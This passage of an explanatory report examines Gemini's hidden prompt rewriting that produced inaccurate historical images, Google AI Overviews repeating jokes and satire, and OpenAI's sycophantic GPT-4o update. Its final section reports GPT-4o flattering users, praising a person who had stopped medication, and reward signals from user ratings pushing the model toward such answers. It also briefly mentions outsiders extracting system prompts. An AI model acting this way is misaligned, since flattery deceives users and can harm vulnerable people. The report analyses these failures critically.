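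Neither Raghavan nor Pichai said how many images had been wrong, what share of historical prompts had triggered the fault, or what tests Google had run before launch. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, came closest to giving a figure. At an event in San Francisco, he blamed the images mostly on "not thorough testing" and said that Gemini should now be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*). He gave no starting failure rate, so if he meant 80% fewer failures, the rate could have dropped from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

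Google could decide on the pause without a published error rate because people could produce the error on demand, and many of them found even one such picture offensive. Three months later, when users complained about AI Overviews in its search results, the company instead argued about how often the errors occurred.

### The rewritten prompts

Raghavan wrote about "tuning" and did not mention that Gemini altered users' prompts before the image model received them. Outsiders had already found evidence of this likely cause before most people had heard of the inaccurate images. About two weeks before the pause, Peter Gostev, an AI specialist, shared a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini reveal the text it submitted when generating an image. McKay reports in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* that Google's version of the prompt added mentions of different ethnicities.

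Gemini's replies also suggested that users' requests were being rewritten out of their sight. When one user asked for pictures of American revolutionaries, Gemini introduced them as "featuring diverse American revolutionaries". Another user asked for the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, who were eight white men. Gemini declined to draw them and instead described a group of various ethnicities with "a balance of genders". It attributed these details to the user, but they don't appear in the request shown in the screenshot preserved by Know Your Meme. The user may have cropped out an earlier message, but a hidden rewrite of the request would produce this confusion.

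According to Ars Technica, OpenAI started using the same technique in DALL-E in July 2022, adding terms such as "Black" or "female" to prompts because the model tended to draw chief executives as white men. OpenAI added the terms when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. A similar rule could easily have produced Gemini's error. "A 1943 German soldier" doesn't specify race or gender either, so a system that looks only for explicit words would treat both prompts the same way. The date and nationality imply what most such soldiers looked like, but a system has to take history into account to use them.

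A reporter at Tom's Guide tried to find out which component was at fault by requesting pictures of medieval England through ImageFX, another Google tool built on Imagen 2. The results were historically accurate. *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (Tom's Guide, 2024) concludes that the problem lay in the instructions Gemini added, not in the image model. The test was small, and ImageFX may have had its own settings, but the result is consistent with Gostev's finding.

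The most detailed account is in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article by Solana in Pirate Wires, an outlet openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. Solana quoted unnamed Google employees, who said that Gemini passed each image request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become several requests, such as one for an Asian mechanic and one for an African American woman with a wrench. They said Google had trained this smaller model on examples that a third model wrote using several pages of diversity instructions. If that is right, Raghavan's "tuning" and the critics' "hidden prompts" describe the same thing, because Google had tuned a model to rewrite prompts. The employees also said that colleagues had warned the Gemini team about the problem before launch, but there is no other evidence for this.

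### What a diversity instruction costs

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later measured how much accuracy image models lose when told to make their images diverse. The researchers could not test Gemini because of the pause, so they used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. They assembled 756 test items, each naming a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. GPT-4o proposed the events and used Wikipedia to label the races or genders involved. Two people checked 130 items and found about 93% of the labels correct.

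The researchers asked each model for the faces of typical participants, first plainly and then with an added sentence calling for diversity. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories or two genders, and the researchers compared the result with the historical labels. These are DALL-E 3's results on race with one of the two added sentences:

| Prompt | Accuracy on the largest group | Accuracy on which groups were present | Excess diversity |
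|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4% | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| With diversity instruction | 72.2% | 56.4% | 31.0% |
| Same, plus "think step by step" | 79.1% | 62.9% | 23.5% |
| Same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% | 14.4% |

The last column gives the number of extra racial groups in the picture as a share of the seven categories. Even with the plain prompt, DALL-E 3 therefore added about 1.3 groups that had not taken part in the event, and the diversity instruction raised this to about 2.2.

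Wan and colleagues report an overall 181.66% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity and an 11.03% fall in accuracy. The first figure overstates the effect on race. It equals the average of DALL-E 3's four results, in which excess racial diversity rose by 50% and 63% while excess gender diversity roughly quadrupled from a very low base. One of the gender results also matches Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

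The bottom rows of the table show the results of two possible fixes. Telling the language model that prepares the prompt to reason step by step helped only partly. The model could correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event, then plan to depict it differently because of the diversity instruction. When the researchers had it consult Wikipedia first, the pictures were more accurate than those made without a diversity instruction.

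Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, cite the Gemini episode as their motivation and prove that some trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose a model must choose among k groups and picks the factually correct one a fraction a of the time. Its answers are as even as possible when it spreads the remaining 1 − a equally over the other groups. On a scale where 0 means that it always names the same group and 1 means that it names all of them equally often, its evenness can then be at most

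−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With four groups, a model that is right 70% of the time can score at most about 0.68, and one that is always right must score zero. But this limit applies to a single set of questions. The proof does not rule out a model that is accurate about the soldiers of 1943 and varied about people walking dogs, provided it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

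Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested whether image models vary the people they draw only when the prompt leaves room for it. They wrote 60 prompts, of which 20 left race and gender open ("farmer") and 40 implied one or the other ("pope", "samurai"), and generated 100 images for each. Of the nine models tested, only Adobe's Firefly showed a marked tendency to add diversity where it did not belong. The others, including Imagen 3, mostly drew too narrow a range of people for the open prompts. The researchers then had a language model work out which attributes each prompt left open and rewrite it accordingly. This gave the best scores of any method they tried, which suggests that rewriting prompts was harmless in itself and that Google's mistake in February 2024 was to do it without regard to context.

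Google's newer image models still seem to err towards too little variety. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares generated people with American census figures and finds that Imagen-4 Fast over-represents white people by 20% in pictures of occupations. The model also under-represents Black people for every prompt where their true share is above 5%. The study tested the image model without any instructions that the Gemini app may add, so it can't show exactly what Google changed. Its results are consistent with Google having reduced the error of too much variety partly by accepting more images with too little.

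Complaints about Gemini's images of popes and Founding Fathers were so effective partly because the history of both groups is well documented. For many other historical prompts, nobody has reliable evidence to check the images against. *Synthetic History* (2025) examines images of everyday activities in broad periods of the past, but could not establish real demographic figures for them. It used a language model's estimates instead, and acknowledges that these are coarse and have their own biases.

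Chatbots have a related difficulty with text. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on treating all groups identically, when some questions have different correct answers for different groups. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports that models still do badly on such questions, and proposes that they may be applying an easy rule, treating everyone the same, instead of making the harder judgment of whether the difference matters.

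### A tuning error or the company's values

Google never denied that it wanted varied pictures. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote on 21 February that Google would continue to aim for them in open-ended prompts. People argued over whether the inaccurate images were an unintended result of that policy or revealed something about the company.

Albergotti took the first view. He wrote that nobody at Google had set out to make the pope a woman, and that the company had made technical errors while hurrying to keep up with competitors. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to solve it in time. Other companies' products support this reading. Brookings's *Rendering misrepresentation* notes that Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers. DALL-E 3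 did the same when Wan and colleagues gave it a diversity instruction. The technique can evidently produce the error without Google's culture, although critics could answer that the whole industry shares that culture.

The statistician Nate Silver thought it too generous to call the images an accident. He wrote that Vikings were "the base case, not an edge case", so Google should have foreseen the results. Ben Thompson quoted him in the newsletter Stratechery and added examples from Gemini's written answers. Gemini did not help promote meat when asked, and it gave no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality rules had caused more harm. Silver reported reproducing one such answer. These answers weaken Google's account, because a tool that adds ethnicities to image prompts cannot explain an answer about net neutrality. Brin conceded that the company did not know why its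 model "leans left in many cases", but said this was unintended and that rival models did it too.

Former employees blamed the company's culture in Block and Reingold's *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (2024). One of them, Shaun Maguire, called the images a symptom of something that had been taking over Google for years, and The Washington Times (2024) repeated his remarks. Maguire had been a partner at Google Ventures until 2019, so he could describe the culture but not how Google built Gemini. Musk blamed Krawczyk personally, and other critics pointed to Krawczyk's political views, according to Hetzner's *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (2024). Krawczyk's views are poor evidence of the instructions Google gave the model.

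The alleged warning before launch would be stronger evidence. If the Gemini team knew what the feature did to historical figures and released it anyway, the failure was a decision rather than an oversight. But Solana, who reported the warning, also found that no employee could name a person responsible, and described teams that rarely worked together and ignored one another's help. That suggests disorganisation at least as much as ideology. Google's test records would show whether anyone had asked for an image of a Viking before 1 February and what they did about the result, but the company did not release them.

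## Google's AI Overviews and the question of how often, May 2024

Three months after the Gemini images, Google faced complaints about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it places above search results. It released them to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, and about a week later users were posting screenshots in which Google recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied on 30 May in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. She conceded that "some odd, inaccurate or unhelpful AI Overviews certainly did show up", but said that many of the screenshots were fake, that the real ones generally came from searches few people make, and that answers breaking Google's content rules were extremely rare.

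### A joke and a satirical article

When someone asked how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, Google suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce "to give it more tackiness". 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traces this advice to an 11-year-old comment on the forum Reddit. The commenter was plainly joking. According to The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*, the commenter also promised that the glue would add "a little unique flavor".

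The advice to eat rocks came from a 2021 article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, in which geologists recommended eating "at least one small rock per day". Google cited a copy on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company, which had reposted the article because its photograph showed one of the company's advisers. In May 2024 ResFrac added a note to its repost, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), welcoming its new "AI visitors".

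Neither answer required the model to make anything up. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*, it is highly likely that the feature uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds pages that match the question and a language model writes an answer from their text. If the best match is a joke, the model can summarize it faithfully and still give a bad answer. Reid called the rocks case a "data void", meaning that hardly any serious page discusses how many rocks to eat, so the satire had little competition. An ordinary list of results might have included the same page, but readers would have seen the headline and the site's name before judging it.

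A third famous answer went wrong at the next step, when the summary reversed what the retrieved page said. Asked how many American presidents had been Muslim, Google named Barack Obama. Domus' *How’s Google’s AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) explains that the source was an accurate academic paper debunking that claim, titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?"

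Reid argued that, because of their retrieval design, AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate" as other products might. Chirag Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press (2024) that this was little comfort, since finding good information is a search engine's core business and people had trusted Google to do it for decades. Later cases also weakened Reid's claim. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes the feature explaining phrases that do not exist, and Google acknowledged that hallucinations can occur.

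### The forged screenshots

Reid was right that some of the shared answers were fake. One widely shared image appeared to show Google passing on a Reddit user's suggestion that a depressed person jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The first version of The New York Times' *Google’s A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) treated it as real, and the newspaper issued a correction on 24 May after a Google spokeswoman said the answer had never appeared. A user-written note on X, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), identified the account that had made the image by editing the page in a browser. The musician Lil Nas X posted another apparent fake about depression, according to NBC News' *Glue on pizza?*. Quartz still listed the bridge answer among the genuine ones in its report on Reid's post.

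Readers could not tell the real screenshots from the fake ones by plausibility, because the real answers were about as absurd as the invented ones. Reid advised anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. As with the Gemini images, failing to reproduce an answer proved little, because answers vary by chance and the company may already have intervened. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* notes, citing The Verge, that Google was deleting embarrassing answers by hand after users posted them. Google's first public reply, from the spokeswoman Lara Levin, mentioned examples that "were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", but only "doctored" implies dishonesty.

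The glue and rocks answers were credible despite this doubt because anyone could open their sources, the Reddit thread and the ResFrac page, and find nearly the same words. Reporters had also obtained some answers themselves. Fortune (2024) quotes an overview produced by a reporter's query, according to which the right rocks "contain minerals that are important for your body's health".

### One in 7 million

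The only failure rate in Reid's post was for answers that broke Google's content policies, which Google had found in fewer than one in 7 million of the "unique queries" that produced an overview. This figure covers only answers that are "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", though many readers could easily have taken it for an overall error rate. It leaves out answers that are merely false, such as the overview that said Andrew Jackson graduated from college in 2005.

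Most of the famous examples may have fallen outside the count as well. The Associated Press reported that Google fixed the Obama answer immediately because it violated the company's content policies, but handled cases such as the rocks answer through broader quality improvements. Reid did not say whether the glue answer violated the policies. She said only that the overall accuracy of AI Overviews was "on par with" that of featured snippets, the older boxes that display a passage from a web page, and she gave no figure for either.

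Harmful answers are also harder to count than obscene ones. The Associated Press asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat and showed the overview to Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist at Purdue University. She found it mostly correct, but said the missing information could make someone ill or kill them. The overview listed solid white flesh as a feature to look for in puffballs, but many potentially deadly lookalikes also have it. A reviewer checking for forbidden content could easily miss that omission.

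The denominator, "unique queries", presumably counts each wording once, no matter how many people typed it. The share of displayed answers that broke the rules could therefore be higher or lower than the reported figure.

It is unclear how Google looked for violations. Reid gave the number right after saying that the company had been monitoring feedback and external reports. If Google counted only reported violations, it missed any that nobody noticed or bothered to report. If it used a random sample, it would have needed about 21 million answers, even with no violations among them, to support a rate below one in 7 million at the usual 95% confidence. Staff could not have read that many in two weeks, so software would have had to do most of the judging, and Reid described no such check.

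Outsiders had no practical way to test the figure. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) built an automated system that searched Google around the clock and collected 7,583 overviews in 40 days. At that pace, collecting the 21 million needed for a test would take about 300 years.

The number may well be accurate as a measure of how often forbidden content appeared, but most users were complaining about false answers.

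### What Google changed anyway

Google made more than a dozen changes despite the low rate. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions that should not get an overview, limited the use of satire, and restricted the use of forum posts and other user-written content that might give misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of queries where they had not been helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions.

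Users saw fewer overviews as a result. The New York Times repeated six searches that had previously produced overviews, and only one still did, although results can vary by user and location. The searches that lost their summaries included how to clean a fabric sofa and how to get coffee out of a carpet. Google would have had no reason to remove summaries from such ordinary searches if it believed its errors were confined to trick questions.

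Reid wrote that the odd searches had "highlighted some specific areas that we needed to improve", which is a good reason to take a rare fault seriously. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, but the answer exposed a weakness that could affect other searches. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* reported that the writer Parker Molloy ran further tests and found that the system could not tell news from satire. Asked what colour highlighters the CIA uses, Google answered black, which was an Onion joke from 2005. The frequency of the rocks question doesn't show how many other searches lead to a joke, a hoax or a page that the model will misread. Reid's post also gave Google a standard to meet, since it said that accuracy was "paramount" in Search and that overviews show only information backed by top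 web results.

The repairs were incomplete. When the Associated Press asked about mushrooms again on 31 May, it got a different answer that Aime still called "problematic". The glue advice returned in June, and 9to5Google found that the system was now drawing it from news articles about the original mistake. Those articles contained the words "glue" and "pizza", so they had filled the data void.

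People have since created such voids on purpose. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming that he had beaten other technology journalists at an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google ranked him first among journalists known for eating hot dogs. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, quotes Google's reply that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". But people do search for news about famous people. In August 2026, malicious edits to the Wikipedia page of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led Google's search and information panel to report falsely that he had died, according to a summary in OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026).

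### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Independent researchers have since measured what Reid left out, but their results depend heavily on what they count as an error. Her comparison with featured snippets was the first of her claims to be partly tested. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care and judged the answers by hand. On the 22% of result pages that showed both features, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. The researchers measured only whether the answers agreed, not whether they were true. But if those inconsistencies were real contradictions, at least one answer in each pair was wrong, so the two error rates on those pages must add up to at least 33%, and being on par with featured snippets would be a modest achievement. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets contained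 a medical safeguard.

The most widely reported error rate came from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested the feature for The New York Times. Oumi used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions with known answers, and had its own AI system check the results. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the hardest questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. One wrong answer gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986.

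Google told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the study had "serious holes". It objected that one AI had graded another, using an old benchmark that was full of errors and did not reflect real searches. A faulty answer key could have made some correct overviews look wrong. It would not easily explain the improvement, though, since Oumi used the same questions both times, and a six-point difference is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size.

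The objection about real searches applies more strongly to the headline that accompanied the study, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure comes from applying a 9% error rate to all of the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles a year. Xu and colleagues got an overview on only 13.7% of their searches. At that rate, the total would fall from about 51 million wrong answers an hour to 7 million, and even that assumes ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. The Decoder also pointed out that the study did not compare overviews with what people would have learned from the ordinary results.

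Oumi's less quoted finding was that correct answers had become harder to check. In October, 37% of correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, and by February 56% did.

Xu and colleagues examined this problem using 55,393 trending queries collected in March and April 2026. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the pages Google had cited. Of these claims, 11.0% lacked proper support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 verdicts. The researchers could not read most social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim that might have come from them, the share lacking proper support would fall to about 5.3%.

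This method tests whether an overview matches its sources, so the advice to eat rocks would have passed and a true statement with a bad link would have failed. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found that the two kinds of error can be almost unrelated in answers to health questions. They put 3,611 such questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements they could check. Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest.

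Agnoli and colleagues judged accuracy using doctors' lists of what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews, and in a check on 3,000 examples its grades agreed with doctors' grades slightly more closely than the doctors' agreed with one another. Among overviews whose list included a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed it. But when doctors had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made such a claim. The questions came from a test for medical chatbots and were longer than most searches, but the main results held for the shorter questions.

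That 22.2% amounts to about 458 answers, or 13% of all the overviews the researchers graded. Google's figure of one in 7 million was two years old by then and covered every subject, but the choice of questions alone cannot explain so wide a gap. The doctors must have been counting harms that Google's policy did not, such as advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

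## The sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, users complained that an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the first complaints almost at once, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release, although its own tests had favoured the new version. Unlike Google when it answered complaints about AI Overviews, OpenAI did not give a failure rate.

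A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) defines it as a tendency to adjust answers to fit the user's views. Flattery is the most visible form, but OpenAI's full postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A chatbot that encourages a furious employee to resign tonight is sycophantic even if it doesn't compliment them.

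OpenAI had a written rule against this behaviour. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, pointed to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, which states that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Because of this rule, nobody had to argue about what OpenAI intended. Google had published no such rule about historical accuracy before Gemini generated inaccurate images of popes.

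### From release to postmortem

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that it improved "both intelligence and personality". He gave no details, and BGR found only a short paragraph about the update in the release notes.

That same Friday, a user on X told Altman that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and promised to fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The word "lately" suggests that the problem had started before the update, which had been available to everyone for a day at most.

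OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman wrote that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he thought parts were very good. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a post on 29 April, preserved in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would probably reach paying users later that day.

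OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, attributing the sycophancy to too much reliance on "short-term feedback". Simon Willison found it "relatively thin", but thought it notable that the company had posted anything about a chatbot's personality. OpenAI published the full postmortem on 2 May.

### Misspelled questions and bad business plans

Several of the most widely quoted examples came from people who were testing the model. Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked ChatGPT about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English. According to VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT estimated his IQ at 130 to 145 and added that comparing him to most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop". Whiton had designed the question so that nothing in it could justify the praise, though ChatGPT may have had other evidence, since it can draw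 on earlier conversations.

A Reddit user pitched ChatGPT a business selling literal "shit on a stick". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) reproduced part of the reply, which called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the title of the Reddit post, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000. The user published the prompt, so readers could check whether it had asked for enthusiasm and try it themselves.

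The most alarming example came from @AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI. The account wrote to ChatGPT posing as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing that relatives were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Del Valle reported in *New ChatGPT ‘glazes too much,’ says Sam Altman* that a Verge editor entered the same text and got a more measured answer. The difference could be due to chance or to OpenAI's first fix, a new system prompt. VentureBeat dated the original post to 28 April, and if that date is right, the editor was using a version that already had the new prompt.

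Some users saw little wrong with the update. In *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person listed the top Reddit complaints of the previous 12 hours, including one from a user whom the model had declared a prophet in fewer than six messages. Another participant found GPT-4o chattier but otherwise unchanged. A third, who had set up ChatGPT to look for "fellow prophets", pasted in long replies that ChatGPT had written in its defence. In one, ChatGPT wrote that the screenshots left out the earlier conversation. That objection was reasonable, but the replies also attributed the behaviour to upgrades in "emotional discernment", and a chatbot's statements are poor evidence of how its developer trained it.

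The examples showed that GPT-4o could produce extravagant flattery, and they were varied enough that a single odd prompt was an unlikely explanation. They did not show how often it happened. They also did not include answers from the previous version, which would have shown whether the update was responsible. OpenAI could answer both questions from its own records, but it had not checked them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Futurism, wrote that the company seemed unaware of the extent of the problem until people complained on Reddit and Twitter.

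### The two system prompts

OpenAI's quick repair was misleading about the cause. On 28 April, Aidan McLaughlin, who designs model behaviour at the company, wrote that it had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found "an antidote". Readers would naturally have blamed the system message.

Willison asked whether anyone had saved the system prompts from before and after the fix. A user known as Pliny, who specialises in getting models to break their rules, had extracted both, and Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe" with instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

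OpenAI confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem. It had seemed an obvious cause, and on 30 April Willison had written that he would believe it was one unless OpenAI denied it. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt since long before the behaviour changed, so it cannot explain the change by itself, though it may have made the behaviour worse.

The comparison was accurate, but it covered only the system prompt, which outsiders could extract. The update had also changed the model's weights, which nobody outside OpenAI could inspect. According to a second article by VentureBeat (2025), Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session that system prompts are too blunt to control something as subtle as polite disagreement. The new prompt could therefore reduce the flattery for a day or two, but OpenAI still had to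 replace the model.

### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, it repeated post-training, first training the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from the scores they get from the reward signals.

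The reward signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the finished model. Staff usually test many small adjustments separately, then combine the successful ones into a single version.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

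Invented numbers show how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the model writes two replies to a bad business plan. The primary signal gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the scores are

candid: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

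The candid reply scores higher as long as w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Suppose two proposed changes would each raise w by 0.25. Either one alone leaves the candid reply ahead, 7.25 to 6, so each passes when tested separately. Together they raise w to 0.5, and the flattering reply wins, 7 to 6.5. The lead is only half a point, but training repeats the comparison many times and pushes the model in the same direction each time.

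OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and it presented this explanation as an early assessment. It wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

OpenAI's two accounts also leave some doubt about what was new. The April explanation describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the May postmortem calls it an additional signal in this update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, took the postmortem to mean that OpenAI had never used this data to train its models before, which surprised him because the company had been collecting it for years. Earlier updates may have used it differently or given it less weight.

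### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results "generally looked good" |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use and whether it followed the Model Spec | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
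| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide | Nothing specific about sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The small group of users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's launch tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. Its managers therefore had to choose between favourable quantitative results and the unease of some expert testers. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

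The test results gave OpenAI no good reason to discount the testers' judgment. An evaluation of coding does not measure flattery, and the A/B test was misleading because a sycophantic model would be expected to do well in it. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used thumbs ratings to help judge the result. If those ratings rewarded the wrong thing, the same error would have raised the model's score in both training and testing.

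Developers could already test for sycophancy before the update. Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, according to a New York Times investigation. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but also asked what they would have shown. Even with test scores, OpenAI would have needed to decide how much sycophancy was too much.

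### What employees told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published that investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, seven months after the rollback. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The investigation agrees with most of the postmortem but differs on how clearly staff had identified the problem.

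OpenAI had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found the new version, known internally as HH, too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in extravagant language. Three of them said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

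Both accounts could be literally true. The postmortem does mention earlier discussions about the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and a Slack conversation may not have counted as a flag in the formal test. But a reader of the postmortem would think the testers had felt something was wrong without being able to say what. If the three employees are right, the testers had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch, and the company released the update anyway.

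The Times also reported, citing four employees, that people in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. The postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test tracks, but does not mention that the return rate favoured HH.

The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was one of the "last couple of" updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have sacrificed gains in mathematics, science and coding. On 29 April, the company told users that they now had a version with "more balanced behavior". GG was presumably more balanced than HH, but the company left out that GG was sycophantic too.

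In March, a month before the public complaints, Altman and other executives received a surge of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails had put this new behaviour "on our radar".

These people were not complaining, which shows a weakness in relying on user reports to detect sycophancy. Someone whom a model has just called a genius has little reason to report a fault. The public complaints came mainly from people who disliked or mocked the flattery, and they were probably the users it was least likely to harm. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggested in a post quoted by VentureBeat that people had noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy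 only because the model was so bad at it, and that later systems would flatter more skilfully.

### Satisfied testers and angry users

The favourable A/B test and the angry posts are compatible, partly because they reflect different things. The test averaged reactions to individual answers across a group. Nolan quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 reformulation of Coca-Cola that won taste tests but angered customers. Piper guessed that people prefer flattering answers when comparing two replies but come to hate the flattery once it is everywhere.

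Flattery is also easier to recognize when users can compare conversations. A user in the test who was told they had an unusually sharp mind saw only their own conversation and might reasonably have been pleased. After the launch, they could go online, find that ChatGPT had said much the same to someone who spelled poorly, and realize that the compliment was not evidence of their intelligence.

An average can also hide the opinion of a minority. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users that April. If 95% of them had liked the update, the other 5% would have been 25 million people, more than enough to post a large number of complaints on Reddit.

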